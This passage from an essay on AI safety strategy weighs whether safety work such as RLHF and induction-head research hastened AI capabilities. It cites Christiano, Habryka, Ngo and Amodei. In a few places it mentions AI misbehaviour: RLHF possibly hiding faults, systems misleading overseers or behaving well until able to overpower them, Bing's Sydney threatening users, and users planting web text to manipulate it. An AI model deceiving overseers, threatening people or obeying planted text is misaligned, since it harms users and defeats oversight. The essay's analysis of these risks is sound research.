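A different commenter found the argument convincing only if success requires a comprehensive theory of alignment. The commenter thought a less rigorous "craft" might be good enough for AI systems within a certain range of ability. People could then use those systems to improve the craft before anyone builds stronger ones, and repeat this for as long as the craft stays ahead of AI capabilities. The commenter expected progress beyond human level to take years, but thought this approach would probably also require developers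 to agree not to build AI more powerful than they know how to align. On this view, the serial work comes in many short steps, like the gradual extension of Carlsmith's safety range, and a finite threshold ratio makes sense again.

### The serial part of capabilities research

The idea that haste harms safety work more than capabilities work is older than Soares's note. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) suspected that slower growth would be good for friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are good for humanity, because work on unfriendly AI "probably parallelizes better and requires less serial depth of research". *Economic growth and parallelization of work* explains his reasoning that safety work probably depends more on insights that build on one another, while unfriendly AI gains more from computing power.

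Soares's argument also depends on this asymmetry. One commenter asked him for a similar model of building AGI without aligning it. If that task also has a long serial part, then dual-effect research that contributes only to the parallel part hardly brings AGI closer, for the same reason that extra parallel work would be useless for alignment in his model. The commenter guessed that Soares thinks little serial work remains on capabilities, perhaps because something like current methods would be enough. So the case against a project depends on which part of capabilities research it speeds up, which a benchmark score doesn't measure.

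There is little evidence for the asymmetry. The person who started the thread *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* in 2020 found the claim intuitive but could not find an article describing it. One answer cited Yudkowsky's post, and another cited a podcast interview in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano appears to reject the claim.

More recent work gives some reason to expect serial limits in both safety and capabilities research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) proposes that effective research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs, such as researchers and computing power, or the "parallelization technology" that lets people divide the work and combine the results. Engineers improving a robot factory, for instance, have to find, make and test changes over several rounds. Adding engineers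 cannot remove the wait for each round, but a sufficiently accurate simulator would let them run the tests in parallel.

If the same holds for AI, adding many automated researchers might speed up capabilities less than their number suggests. But serial time would then depend partly on current tools, and better tools could shorten it for alignment too. Epoch AI gives Anthropic's teams of AI agents as an example of such a tool. A dual-effect project that improves how agents coordinate could therefore shorten the serial part of capabilities research, which makes the project more dangerous than one that adds more experiments.

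### Research that has to wait for stronger models

In the toy model, the 25 years of serial research start immediately, but some serial research can't start until there is a system worth studying. A commenter gave an example from interpretability. Researchers can't make sense of the features that a shallow network learns from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but they can interpret most of those that a deep network learns from ImageNet photographs. The commenter argued that if interpretability is partly serial, researchers need to work out at which level of capability they would learn the most for the time it takes to get there.

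The interval that matters for such research runs from the arrival of models good enough to study to the arrival of dangerous ones. A project that brings both dates forward by a year doesn't change the interval's length. If another project brings the first date forward by 12 months and the second by 8, researchers gain 4 months.

Another of Soares's commenters made a similar argument about the period between when people understand the basic shape of AGI and when strong superintelligence arrives. The commenter guessed that each doubling of this period might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. Keeping existing systems close to the limit of what is technically possible could help lengthen it. One reader asked why capabilities research by people who care about alignment wouldn't bring the end of the period forward as much as the beginning. Another expected the period to be negative,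 because people would build superintelligence before they understood what it was made of.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks the models of 2026 offer almost endless insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

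If he is right, the time that capabilities research used up before 2023 was little loss to empirical alignment work, although it was a loss to theorists who did not need the models. The same reasoning makes acceleration more harmful now. Once useful models exist, a capability gain can no longer make them arrive sooner, so it mainly brings the end of the interval closer. Only a gain that makes the models much more informative to study could make up for the lost time.

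### Finding the bottleneck

Favouring serial work requires knowing which work is serial. A commenter objected that Soares's advice assumes an ideal allocator who knows where researchers' time will do the most good. In practice, institutions make mistakes, and some of the knowledge about where to assign researchers comes from parallel research.

Scalable oversight research looks for ways to supervise AI systems that are hard for people to check. Another commenter noted that many of these methods also improve capabilities if they work. Some alignment plans depend on them, but for people pursuing other plans, they only reduce the time available. So two researchers could agree on every effect of such a method and still disagree about whether it takes away serial time or makes good use of it.

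It is also uncertain how fixed the serial part is. In the discussion of *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* (2023), commenters suggested giving research groups better managers and training researchers to work with the latest AI models. Hiring more theorists also raises the chance that one of them finds the right concepts, but it may not bring success much sooner because each attempt still takes a minimum amount of time.

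Soares did make an exception for some research that might advance capabilities. He felt much more positive about agent foundations, the theoretical study of goals, decisions and optimisation, for several reasons:

- Its progress on alignment is much more serial than that of most work in the field.
- If it succeeded so well that it boosted capabilities, it would probably also solve a significant part of the alignment problem.
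- The people who do it are less likely to publish record-breaking results.
- Mainstream researchers, whose attention is elsewhere, are less likely to rush to use an idea that leaks.

Only the first of these reasons is about serial time. The second is about the ratio of safety to capability, and the last two are about how far the capability gain will spread, so even Soares did not judge projects by serial time alone. He also did not oppose alignment research in general, which he called humanity's biggest hope.

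He added that unusual research is more likely to shorten timelines a lot, if it shortens them at all. Mainstream research has a better chance of shortening them a little, because someone else would probably have had the same idea a few months or years later. He advised people doing either kind to be careful about publishing. The two kinds can have the same expected effect on timelines but carry different risks. A 2% chance of losing two years and a 50% chance of losing one month both shorten timelines by about half a month on average. But in the toy model, where there is one year to spare, losing a month does no harm and losing two years is fatal.

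### From 26 years to one or two

Forecasts are now much shorter than the 26 years in the example. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that if AI's scaling laws, the steady gains from more computing power, hold for only another year or two, they will probably lead to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If alignment needs 25 serial years and only 2 remain, a project that takes away another month doesn't change the outcome. Short forecasts therefore make the toy model a weaker argument against particular dual-effect projects but a stronger one for a very long slowdown, provided that alignment really does need that many serial years.

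In *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* (2025), Raymond Arnold cited Soares and centred his criticism of Anthropic on whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of research that can't be done in parallel. He put the chance that aligning superintelligence is really hard at 60% or more, and thought that even a 15% chance of needing a pause of 10 to 30 years would make it wrong to race. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, agreed that 15% would matter but put the chance of needing a pause of ten years or more at about 5%, and later at 2% to 5%. He added that he might give a much higher probability to the claim that alignment takes at least some number of serial years of work with models stronger than today's. So they disagree partly about how many serial years alignment needs, and partly about whether those years can begin before stronger models exist.

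Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee speaking for himself, questioned whether anyone has to solve the whole problem at once. He suggested that a moderately powerful AI might help align a slightly stronger one, and so on until AI can help the world end the period of acute danger. Arnold found this reasonable but was still worried, because he thought that an AI able to help that much would need only slightly different training to become dangerous, and that the philosophically hard parts would remain.

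AI systems that do research could shorten the serial part if they think faster than people, but they may speed up the parallel part first. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) found that AI was rapidly automating technical execution, but that people still had to turn vague worries into precise questions and decide which directions matter. Africa thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months. That would make serial work limit progress even more. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, disputes the forecast that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. It argues that the main obstacle lies in institutions, whose capacity also takes time to build.

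By late 2026 the argument had turned to how much time a slowdown should provide. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used for alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants the time for better operations, alignment, interpretability and testing. Much of the testing and operational work can be done in parallel, so his estimate is most plausible if the remaining work that must be done in sequence won't take long.

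Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He did not expect a year or two to be enough, even with AI accelerating the safety research.

The proposed measures are small by either standard. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He instead proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland modelled how much each measure would delay two milestones, assuming developers kept to the waiting periods throughout the rapid phase of AI progress.

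| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He expected that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher about the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compared Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop.

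A single dual-effect project could cancel delays this short. If the 14-day wait postpones full automation of AI research by two weeks, a safety method that also brings it forward by two weeks cancels that delay. This is a bad trade unless the method provides something alignment researchers could not have produced in those two weeks.

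## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: what changes if others would have done it

The dispute over RLHF also depends on what others would have produced anyway. Safety researchers at OpenAI developed the method for language models, and in 2022 the company used it to train ChatGPT. Critics hold those researchers partly responsible for the surge in AI investment that followed. A common defence is that someone else would soon have done the same work, but that alone doesn't settle whether the work lowered risk.

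### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. At that stage it can continue a passage fluently, but it may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. Developers then typically train it in three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.
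2. The model writes several answers to each request, and people rank them. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer.
3. The language model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

If r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for two answers, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

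P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Reinforcement learning then tries to raise the average value of

r(answer) − β log(p / p₀),

where p is the probability that the model now gives to its answer and p₀ is the probability it gave after supervised fine-tuning. The number β controls how strongly training discourages change. Without that term, the model could drift towards strange answers that score highly although people would dislike them.

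People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write a good one, so a model can learn things from their rankings that it cannot learn by imitating their answers.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano began working on RLHF full time at OpenAI in 2017. He considered using feedback generated by a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that human feedback would be more compelling. In the paper they published that year with colleagues, people chose between pairs of short video clips to train AI systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games. About 900 choices were enough to teach one simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to define with a formula.

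An early attempt to apply the method to language models did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017, then built a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. A later team produced InstructGPT, which OpenAI announced in January 2022. Human raters preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

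ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) also traces it to a second safety project, WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. John Schulman was working on WebGPT at OpenAI when Ngo, who had worked on safety at DeepMind, joined in 2021. Schulman argued that models would be more honest if they could look things up, and several safety researchers joined him. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing.

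### Adding replaceability to the condition

Replaceability is the share of a project's effect that would have happened in time without it, which here means before AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Let gS and gC be the safety and capability gains that a project produces, and let qS and qC be the shares of them that would have come anyway. The changes that count are then

dS = (1 − qS) gS and dC = (1 − qC) gC,

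so the ratio of safety to capability becomes

dS/dC = (gS/gC) × (1 − qS)/(1 − qC).

The invented project from the earlier models produced 1 safeguard and 4 abilities. Its ratio of safeguards to abilities, 0.25, was below the race model's threshold of 0.3. If half of its safety gain and 80% of its capability gain would have come anyway, the project adds only 0.5 safeguards and 0.8 abilities, and its ratio rises to 0.625, well above the threshold. If instead 80% of the safety gain and half of the capability gain would have come anyway, it adds 0.2 safeguards and 2 abilities, and the ratio falls to 0.1.

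If both shares are 90%, the project adds 0.1 safeguards and 0.4 abilities. The ratio is still 0.25, so the project still raises risk, but only a tenth as much. When a small project's safeguards and abilities are equally replaceable, replaceability changes the size of the project's effect but not whether it raises or lowers risk. So "someone else would have done it" is a good reason to think that a harmful project did little harm, but not that it was beneficial, and it reduces the credit for a beneficial project by the same proportion.

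When qC and qS are both high, a small difference between them can change the sign of a project's net effect. With qC at 95% and qS at 93%, the example project's ratio rises to 0.35 and the project passes. If those two figures are swapped, the ratio falls to about 0.18 and the project fails. Nobody can estimate what would have happened to within two percentage points, but the project's whole effect is small in such cases, so a mistake about its sign does less damage.

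### Results that only arrive earlier

Often a project only makes a result appear sooner. Suppose another group would have produced the same method two years later. If dangerous AI is one year away, the other group would have been too late, so none of the project's contribution is replaceable. If it is five years away, the other group's method would have brought the same direct gains in time, and the project adds only what people do with the two extra years.

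Suppose that safety research building on the method produces 1 safeguard a year, and that commercial work building on it produces 2 abilities a year. A two-year lead adds 2 safeguards and 4 abilities, for a ratio of 0.5. If fS and fC are these yearly amounts, and aS and aC are the number of years by which each kind of follow-up work starts earlier, the general form is

dS/dC = (fS × aS) / (fC × aC).

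A project can give safety research and capabilities research head starts of different lengths. If, without the project, companies would have built products on the method within six months but safety researchers would have taken two years to start on it, the project adds two safeguards and only one ability. An early start helps most with serial research, where each step depends on the one before.

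### Researchers freed for other work

When a safety team produces something that a capabilities team would otherwise have made, the capabilities team can work on something else. In the example with qS at 50% and qC at 80%, other people would have produced 3.2 of the 4 abilities. If those people now produce half as many elsewhere, or 1.6, the project's real capability effect rises from 0.8 to 2.4, and its ratio falls from 0.625 to 0.21, which is below the threshold.

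Half may be too high, because extra researchers in a crowded field add less than the average researcher does. Christiano once guessed that 10% more people working on capabilities would speed up progress by perhaps 3%. If the freed researchers are similarly productive, they recover three tenths of the lost output. The project's ratio is then 0.28, still slightly too low. But the project also frees the safety researchers who would otherwise have had to produce half a safeguard. If they also recover three tenths, the ratio rises to 0.37 and the project passes.

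So a high qC is a weaker defense of a project's reputation than it may seem. Estimating qC properly requires knowing who would have done the work and what they did instead.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano published a defence of his RLHF work in early 2023. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people to evaluate a system's actions and train it to produce the ones they rated highly. He expected this to have problems with more powerful systems, because people would struggle to judge the consequences of the systems' actions, and a system might behave well until it could overpower its overseers.

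He wanted to work on remedies such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, and iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to evaluate harder tasks. All of these depend on learning from expensive human judgements. Most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 considered that impractical, but RLHF showed that it could work. He also thought researchers learn more by building a basic solution and studying how it fails than by arguing about its failures in advance.

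He also argued that RLHF was not very important to companies' profits at the time, because imitation learning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, and developers had other ways to fix obvious faults. He accepted that RLHF was becoming more important, but thought this made it more certain that someone else would do it. More generally, he expected safety research to contribute little to total progress in capabilities, because few people do it and they are not trying to advance capabilities.

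His wild guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress in those years by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of three and a half years is about four days. He placed himself among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but outside the top 10.

Some critics doubted that RLHF improved safety. It rewards answers that look good to the people judging them, so it may hide a model's faults without removing them. Christiano replied that researchers could still train models without RLHF, and that RLHF made it easier to create realistic examples of models misleading their overseers. He didn't believe that visible faults would have forced companies to find deep solutions without RLHF, because they would have tried many other quick fixes first.

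He wrote that each RLHF project needs an argument that it helps with an important failure, and he did not claim that all such work is beneficial. In another discussion he proposed a version of the difference model: multiply the amount by which a project shortens timelines by an exchange rate, then weigh the result against safety progress. He complained that people who worried about capability side effects rarely made such estimates.

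### ChatGPT's effect on investment

In response, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as an extra $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's valuation and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3.

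Christiano first called the figure totally unreasonable. He thought that people had underestimated language models and would have corrected this anyway, probably by the time OpenAI released GPT-4. He thought it was better to measure how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how long. He also listed other causes of the boom, including Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the success of earlier models. He argued that if each had as large an effect as Habryka attributed to ChatGPT, together they would explain far more variation in investment than there was.

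One reader pointed out that individual people's effects can correctly add up to more than their combined effect. If two people found a company that neither would have founded alone, each is responsible for all of its value, so their separate effects add up to twice that value.

Much of the disagreement was about what counts as AI investment. Habryka estimated the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion, including spending inside large technology companies. He guessed that it varied by about 50% from year to year and that half of this variation, $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on the success of products. His $10 billion was 8% to 20% of that half. Another reader thought the total was inflated and guessed that the largest companies would together spend closer to $50 billion.

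Once Christiano understood how broad the definition was, he said he could probably accept an increase of 2% to 5%. He guessed that this would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. His guess about extra researchers gives a similar result. If 10% more effort speeds progress by 3%, then 2% to 5% more effort for a year adds roughly two to five and a half days of progress.

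Habryka expected the same money to have a larger effect. He thought much of it would go directly towards AGI, making each dollar three to five times as harmful as other AI spending. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in AI investment because of ChatGPT | Probably 2–5% | $10 billion, or 2–5% |
| How much sooner AGI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
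| How much of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF | Little, since supervised training would have had a very similar effect | At least half |

If RLHF caused half of Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks, it brought AGI forward by 4 to 8 weeks. On McAleese's guess that a year of alignment research removes about one percentage point of risk, losing that time adds about 0.08 to 0.15 percentage points of risk. In the race model, RLHF would still have lowered risk if it advanced safety by more than eight weeks. So even with Habryka's numbers, one needs a low estimate of RLHF's benefits to conclude that it was harmful.

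But an estimate in weeks leaves out some of what worried him most. He thought that ChatGPT had brought Google and Microsoft into the race, that they would be less careful than the existing laboratories, and that regulation would become much harder. Another reader thought regulation might become easier, because large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and sudden advances might make the public more willing to support regulation.

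### How much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT

The closest thing to a comparison is between two OpenAI models in the GPT-3.5 family, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Only the later one, text-davinci-003, had gone through reinforcement learning with a reward model. Developers could use text-davinci-002 before ChatGPT came out, and text-davinci-003 appeared only days before it. A reader who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year noticed a large improvement with text-davinci-002 and a much less clear one with text-davinci-003. Another reader found ChatGPT noticeably better at conversation than text-davinci-002.

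If text-davinci-002 was nearly as good, RLHF may have mattered less than ChatGPT's free and convenient chat window. But OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the models, which would weaken the comparison. And because text-davinci-002 had itself learned from outputs that people rated highly, the comparison shows what reinforcement learning added to human ratings, but is little evidence of how good a model would have been without any ratings.

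Ngo cites the InstructGPT result as evidence that supervised training could not have replaced RLHF. But the result compares InstructGPT, which had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with a larger GPT-3 model that had gone through neither. It therefore shows the combined effect of both steps, not how much reinforcement learning added. Beth Barnes, who commented on his draft, thought the result was probably exaggerated because InstructGPT had trained on the preferences of the same group of raters who evaluated it. Ngo found this plausible but didn't think it changed his point much.

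Average quality may also be the wrong measure for a company deciding whether to release a chatbot. One reader guessed that RLHF is only slightly better than supervised training at producing good answers, but much better at preventing bad ones. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, seemed to support this in February 2023, when it insulted and threatened users. Habryka thought Microsoft had probably used supervised training without RLHF, and called the chatbot economically unviable. Others replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Users were also manipulating it by planting text on web pages for it to find. Sydney shows how much bad behaviour can hurt a product, but it doesn't establish that only RLHF could have prevented that behaviour.

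### Inevitable costs and counterfactual benefits

Habryka also objected to how supporters of RLHF had argued for it. He recalled them telling him over the previous two years that the work mattered because it might well not happen without them. They had also doubted that RLHF would remove an obstacle to commercial products. Once it apparently had, they could not defend the work by saying that others would have done it anyway unless they gave up their earlier claim to its benefits. A commenter on Ngo's essay later described this general pattern as "a kind of accounting fraud", in which people treat the good effects of their actions as counterfactual but not the bad ones.

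Christiano answered that he had always thought RLHF was certain to come sooner or later, and that the value lay in doing it earlier and in a better way. Another reader claimed that the work was neutral at best if others would have done it anyway, and harmful if they would not have. Christiano rejected both claims. He wrote that most science makes things happen sooner, which matters a lot, and that if the work did speed up capabilities, the harm still had to be weighed against the benefits.

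Critics charge that supporters set qC close to 1 and qS close to 0 in the formula. That would be a mistake for the direct effects of RLHF, because anyone else who trained a model this way would have made it both more useful and better behaved. The two shares should therefore be about equal. As a commenter on Ngo's essay pointed out, companies also have their own reasons to fix faults that customers and executives can see, so making a chatbot less offensive is probably among the most replaceable kinds of safety work.

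The share of indirect effects that would have happened anyway can differ between costs and benefits, especially when the commercial value arrives late. Christiano said his team worked on RLHF before it mattered much commercially, and that others would have done it once it did. In 2018, language models earned almost nothing, so an early version of RLHF could bring in little investment, but safety researchers could start building on it at once. They would gain several years while companies gained perhaps a few months, so nearly all the costs could have happened without the early work, while most of the benefits could have depended on it. This holds only if safety researchers made good use of the extra years.

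Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with models about the size of Curie, a smaller relative of GPT-3. He underestimated the size needed by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up work did not go well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only later. He called this the most compelling argument against the impact of his work, because researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied problems better suited to small models.

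Ngo is harsher, writing that, to a first approximation, the next step that RLHF was supposed to make possible never came. Anthropic instead had AI systems do more and more of the judging, for example by using AI feedback in place of human feedback. If he is right, fS was small, and a long lead multiplied by a small yearly gain may not have offset even a modest acceleration.

Besides the benefit of timing, Christiano claimed that developers would benefit from adopting a clean method with an explicit reward they could change, instead of a collection of quick fixes. One reader remembered when alignment researchers worried about having to write human values directly into a program, and counted it as progress that developers now expected to use something like RLHF. The research still made a difference in these ways if companies would otherwise have settled on something worse, but nobody has measured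 how much these benefits reduce the risk from more powerful systems.

### Who the others were

Christiano thought ChatGPT would probably have used RLHF even without his work. He pointed out that Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning, had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, and wanted to make useful things. Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman was also motivated by safety. He wanted examples of RLHF teams at other organisations that Christiano and his colleagues had not influenced.

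Ngo's history supports Habryka here. After leaving OpenAI, Irving led DeepMind's work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, later said he had not expected it to work because reinforcement learning seemed too easy an answer. Former OpenAI employees at Anthropic trained a similar assistant before ChatGPT came out. The people most likely to replace OpenAI's safety researchers were therefore other safety researchers, many of whom justified their work by saying that someone else would do it. Ngo calls this a colossal coordination failure.

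Suppose three safety-minded groups are each considering the same project. If one holds back, each of the other two has a 60% chance of producing the result in time, and companies without a safety motive have a 30% chance, all independently. The chance that someone else produces it is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 89%, so each group can truthfully say that its own decision changes the chance by at most 11 percentage points. But if all three hold back, the chance drops to 30%, so their joint decision can change it by up to 70 points, more than six times as much.

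The larger figure applies to a funder or professional norm that influences all three groups. It applies to the safety gain as well, so it increases the size of a project's net effect, whether good or bad. A good effect could become bad, or the reverse, only if the remaining companies would replace one kind of gain more readily than the other. They would probably replace the capabilities gain more readily, since a company without a safety motive has more reason to build a better product than to study how its training might fail with stronger systems. This strengthens the case for a project, but only if the project includes such a study.

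There is also evidence that capability ideas are hard to hold back. Ngo reports that Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, knew about chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out its reasoning) more than a year before it became widely known. Janus didn't publicise it widely, partly out of concern about advancing capabilities, but others found it anyway. Simple ideas like this may have a qC close to 1 if dangerous AI is several years off, though a year's delay can still matter if people build on the idea in the meantime.

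### The overhang argument

Christiano also argued that holding back RLHF would have done less good than the length of the delay suggests. People would have underestimated AI for longer, then suddenly invested once they noticed their mistake. He preferred a world in which training the first transformative AI costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion, because the second leaves more room for a sudden increase in spending. Unused potential of this kind is called an overhang. He also expected researchers to do most of the useful safety work once they had systems close to the dangerous ones, which makes time gained earlier less valuable.

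In this argument, qC is high because later progress would have caught up. The acceleration still does some harm, since Christiano thought these effects would cancel most, but not all, of the benefit of a delay.

Catching up also requires some other limit on progress. If each advance makes the next one easier, an early start leads to further gains. Ngo complains that people picked whichever input they wanted to speed up and assumed that something else would remain scarce. They usually assumed it would be computer hardware, but AI companies now invest enough to expand its supply. Some safety researchers also expect AI to improve its own software very quickly without needing more hardware. If so, a shortage of chips would do little to limit progress. Ngo doesn't expect this, but he thinks it is inconsistent for those who do to rely on the overhang argument.

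### Reinforcement learning since ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning has since become much more important to capabilities, but its rewards increasingly come from sources other than people's preferences. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length. For R1, much of the reward came from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer was correct or a program passed its tests. This approach is now a standard part of training the strongest models.

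The change affects the case for RLHF in two opposite ways. Automatic checks need no human rankings, and companies had obvious commercial reasons to try them, so they would probably have applied reinforcement learning to language models even if nobody had developed RLHF. This raises the estimate of qC. But RLHF gave laboratories staff, software and experience for applying reinforcement learning to very large models. If this made reasoning models arrive sooner, Christiano's estimates left out a downside, because he assumed that RLHF mainly made models more useful and did not increase the capabilities most relevant to risk. Reasoning is one of those capabilities, and no published estimate separates RLHF's contribution to reasoning from that of later work.

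Ngo's reassessment also leaves the net effect unresolved. He is not confident that accelerating AI has been bad for the world, because he thinks nobody can reliably calculate consequences on that scale. He is confident only that people who tend to achieve the opposite of what they intend should not have great power. He proposes that people state in advance which beliefs their decisions depend on and publicly admit when those beliefs prove wrong. For a project like RLHF, this would mean recording estimates of qS and qC before starting, when nobody yet knows which answer will be convenient.

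The question of whether others would do the work anyway may arise next for scalable oversight. Automatic checks do not cover tasks such as writing a good research plan, and Ngo thinks the difficulty of grading these tasks could be the next big bottleneck for capabilities. He expects most of the resulting methods to be good enough to train current models but not to oversee much stronger ones reliably. Companies would then have strong reason to develop the methods themselves, and safety researchers who did it for them would add little to safety unless they also solved the harder problem of overseeing the stronger models.

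## Induction heads and Hungry Hungry Hippos: ideas that others put to use

OpenAI's safety researchers built RLHF, and the company turned it into a product. When interpretability research raises capabilities, it is more often because people at other organizations read about a discovery and apply it. In March 2022, researchers at Anthropic published an explanation of how language models pick up patterns from the text they are given. By the end of the year, a group at Stanford and Buffalo had used it to help design an alternative to the transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models.

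### How an induction head works

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If token A came just before token B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next.

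The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. Suppose a story mentions "Professor Quill" and later reaches the word "Professor" again. The first head has already tagged every token with the one before it, so "Quill" is tagged "Professor". The induction head then attends to the token whose tag matches the current word, which is "Quill", and raises the probability that "Quill" comes next. This works for any pair of tokens, even one that never occurred in training, so Olsson and colleagues could identify induction heads by giving models repeated sequences of random tokens.

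"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" linked induction heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to predict text better as it sees more of it. The paper measured this ability as the prediction error on the 500th token minus the error on the 50th. In the transformers studied during training, most of the ability appeared in a short period early on, just as the induction heads formed. When a change to the architecture made the heads form at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted with them. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the ability. For large models the paper had only correlations, and it calls the evidence circumstantial.

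Later work strengthened it somewhat. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of disabling every induction head in three language models that were predicting artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

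Olsson and colleagues did this work for safety reasons. They hoped that understanding a model's internal structure would help people fix its problems more systematically, and they thought researchers might learn from the sudden appearance of induction heads how a dangerous behaviour could appear suddenly. Their work did not itself make any model more capable.

### What H3 and Hyena took from the discovery

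Attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model keeps a running summary of the text and updates it at each token, which takes much less computation for long texts. In 2022 such models were still clearly worse than transformers at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) investigated why.

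"Hungry Hungry Hippos" tested state space models on two small artificial tasks. In the induction head task, a model has to recall which token followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and, given "a" again, has to answer "2". The paper used these tasks because Olsson and colleagues had argued that the ability to solve variants of them accounts for most in-context learning. Existing state space models did badly, which suggested that they could not remember what came after a particular token or compare tokens across the sequence.

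The H3 layer supplies both. It computes three signals from the text, Q, K and V, and combines them as

output = Q × diagonal(shift(K) × V).

The shift step delays K by one token, so when the layer reads "2" it also has the preceding "a". Multiplying by V lets the "2" through because it followed "a". The diagonal step stores the "2" for the rest of the sequence, and multiplying by Q releases it when "a" appears again. The shift step does the same job as the transformer head that records each token's predecessor.

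Fu and colleagues compared H3 with two earlier state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between, so lower is better.

| | S4D | Gated State Spaces | H3 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the induction head task | 35.6% | 6.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on associative recall | 86.0% | 78.0% | 99.8% | 100% |
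| Perplexity on web text | 24.9 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 20.6 |
| Perplexity with two attention layers added | | 19.8 | 19.6 | |

In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised H3 to any number of steps and replaced its state space models with more flexible filters. They cited Olsson and colleagues as part of the evidence that language models use only a small portion of what attention can do. They also made the recall tests harder by using longer sequences and larger vocabularies. On sequences of about 131,000 tokens, Hyena answered 97.2% of recall questions correctly and H3 answered 0.6%. At 355 million parameters, Hyena roughly matched a transformer's perplexity with about 20% less computation.

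### How much credit induction heads deserve

Fu and colleagues say interpretability informed H3's design and their choice of tests, but most of H3's parts came from other research. They describe the layer as loosely inspired by linear attention, a form of attention that needs less compute, developed earlier by other researchers. They took the diagonal step from S4D. For associative recall, they cite a 2016 paper on neural networks with short-term memory, published six years before the work on induction heads. Their method for running the layer quickly on graphics chips adapts classical signal processing and does not draw on interpretability.

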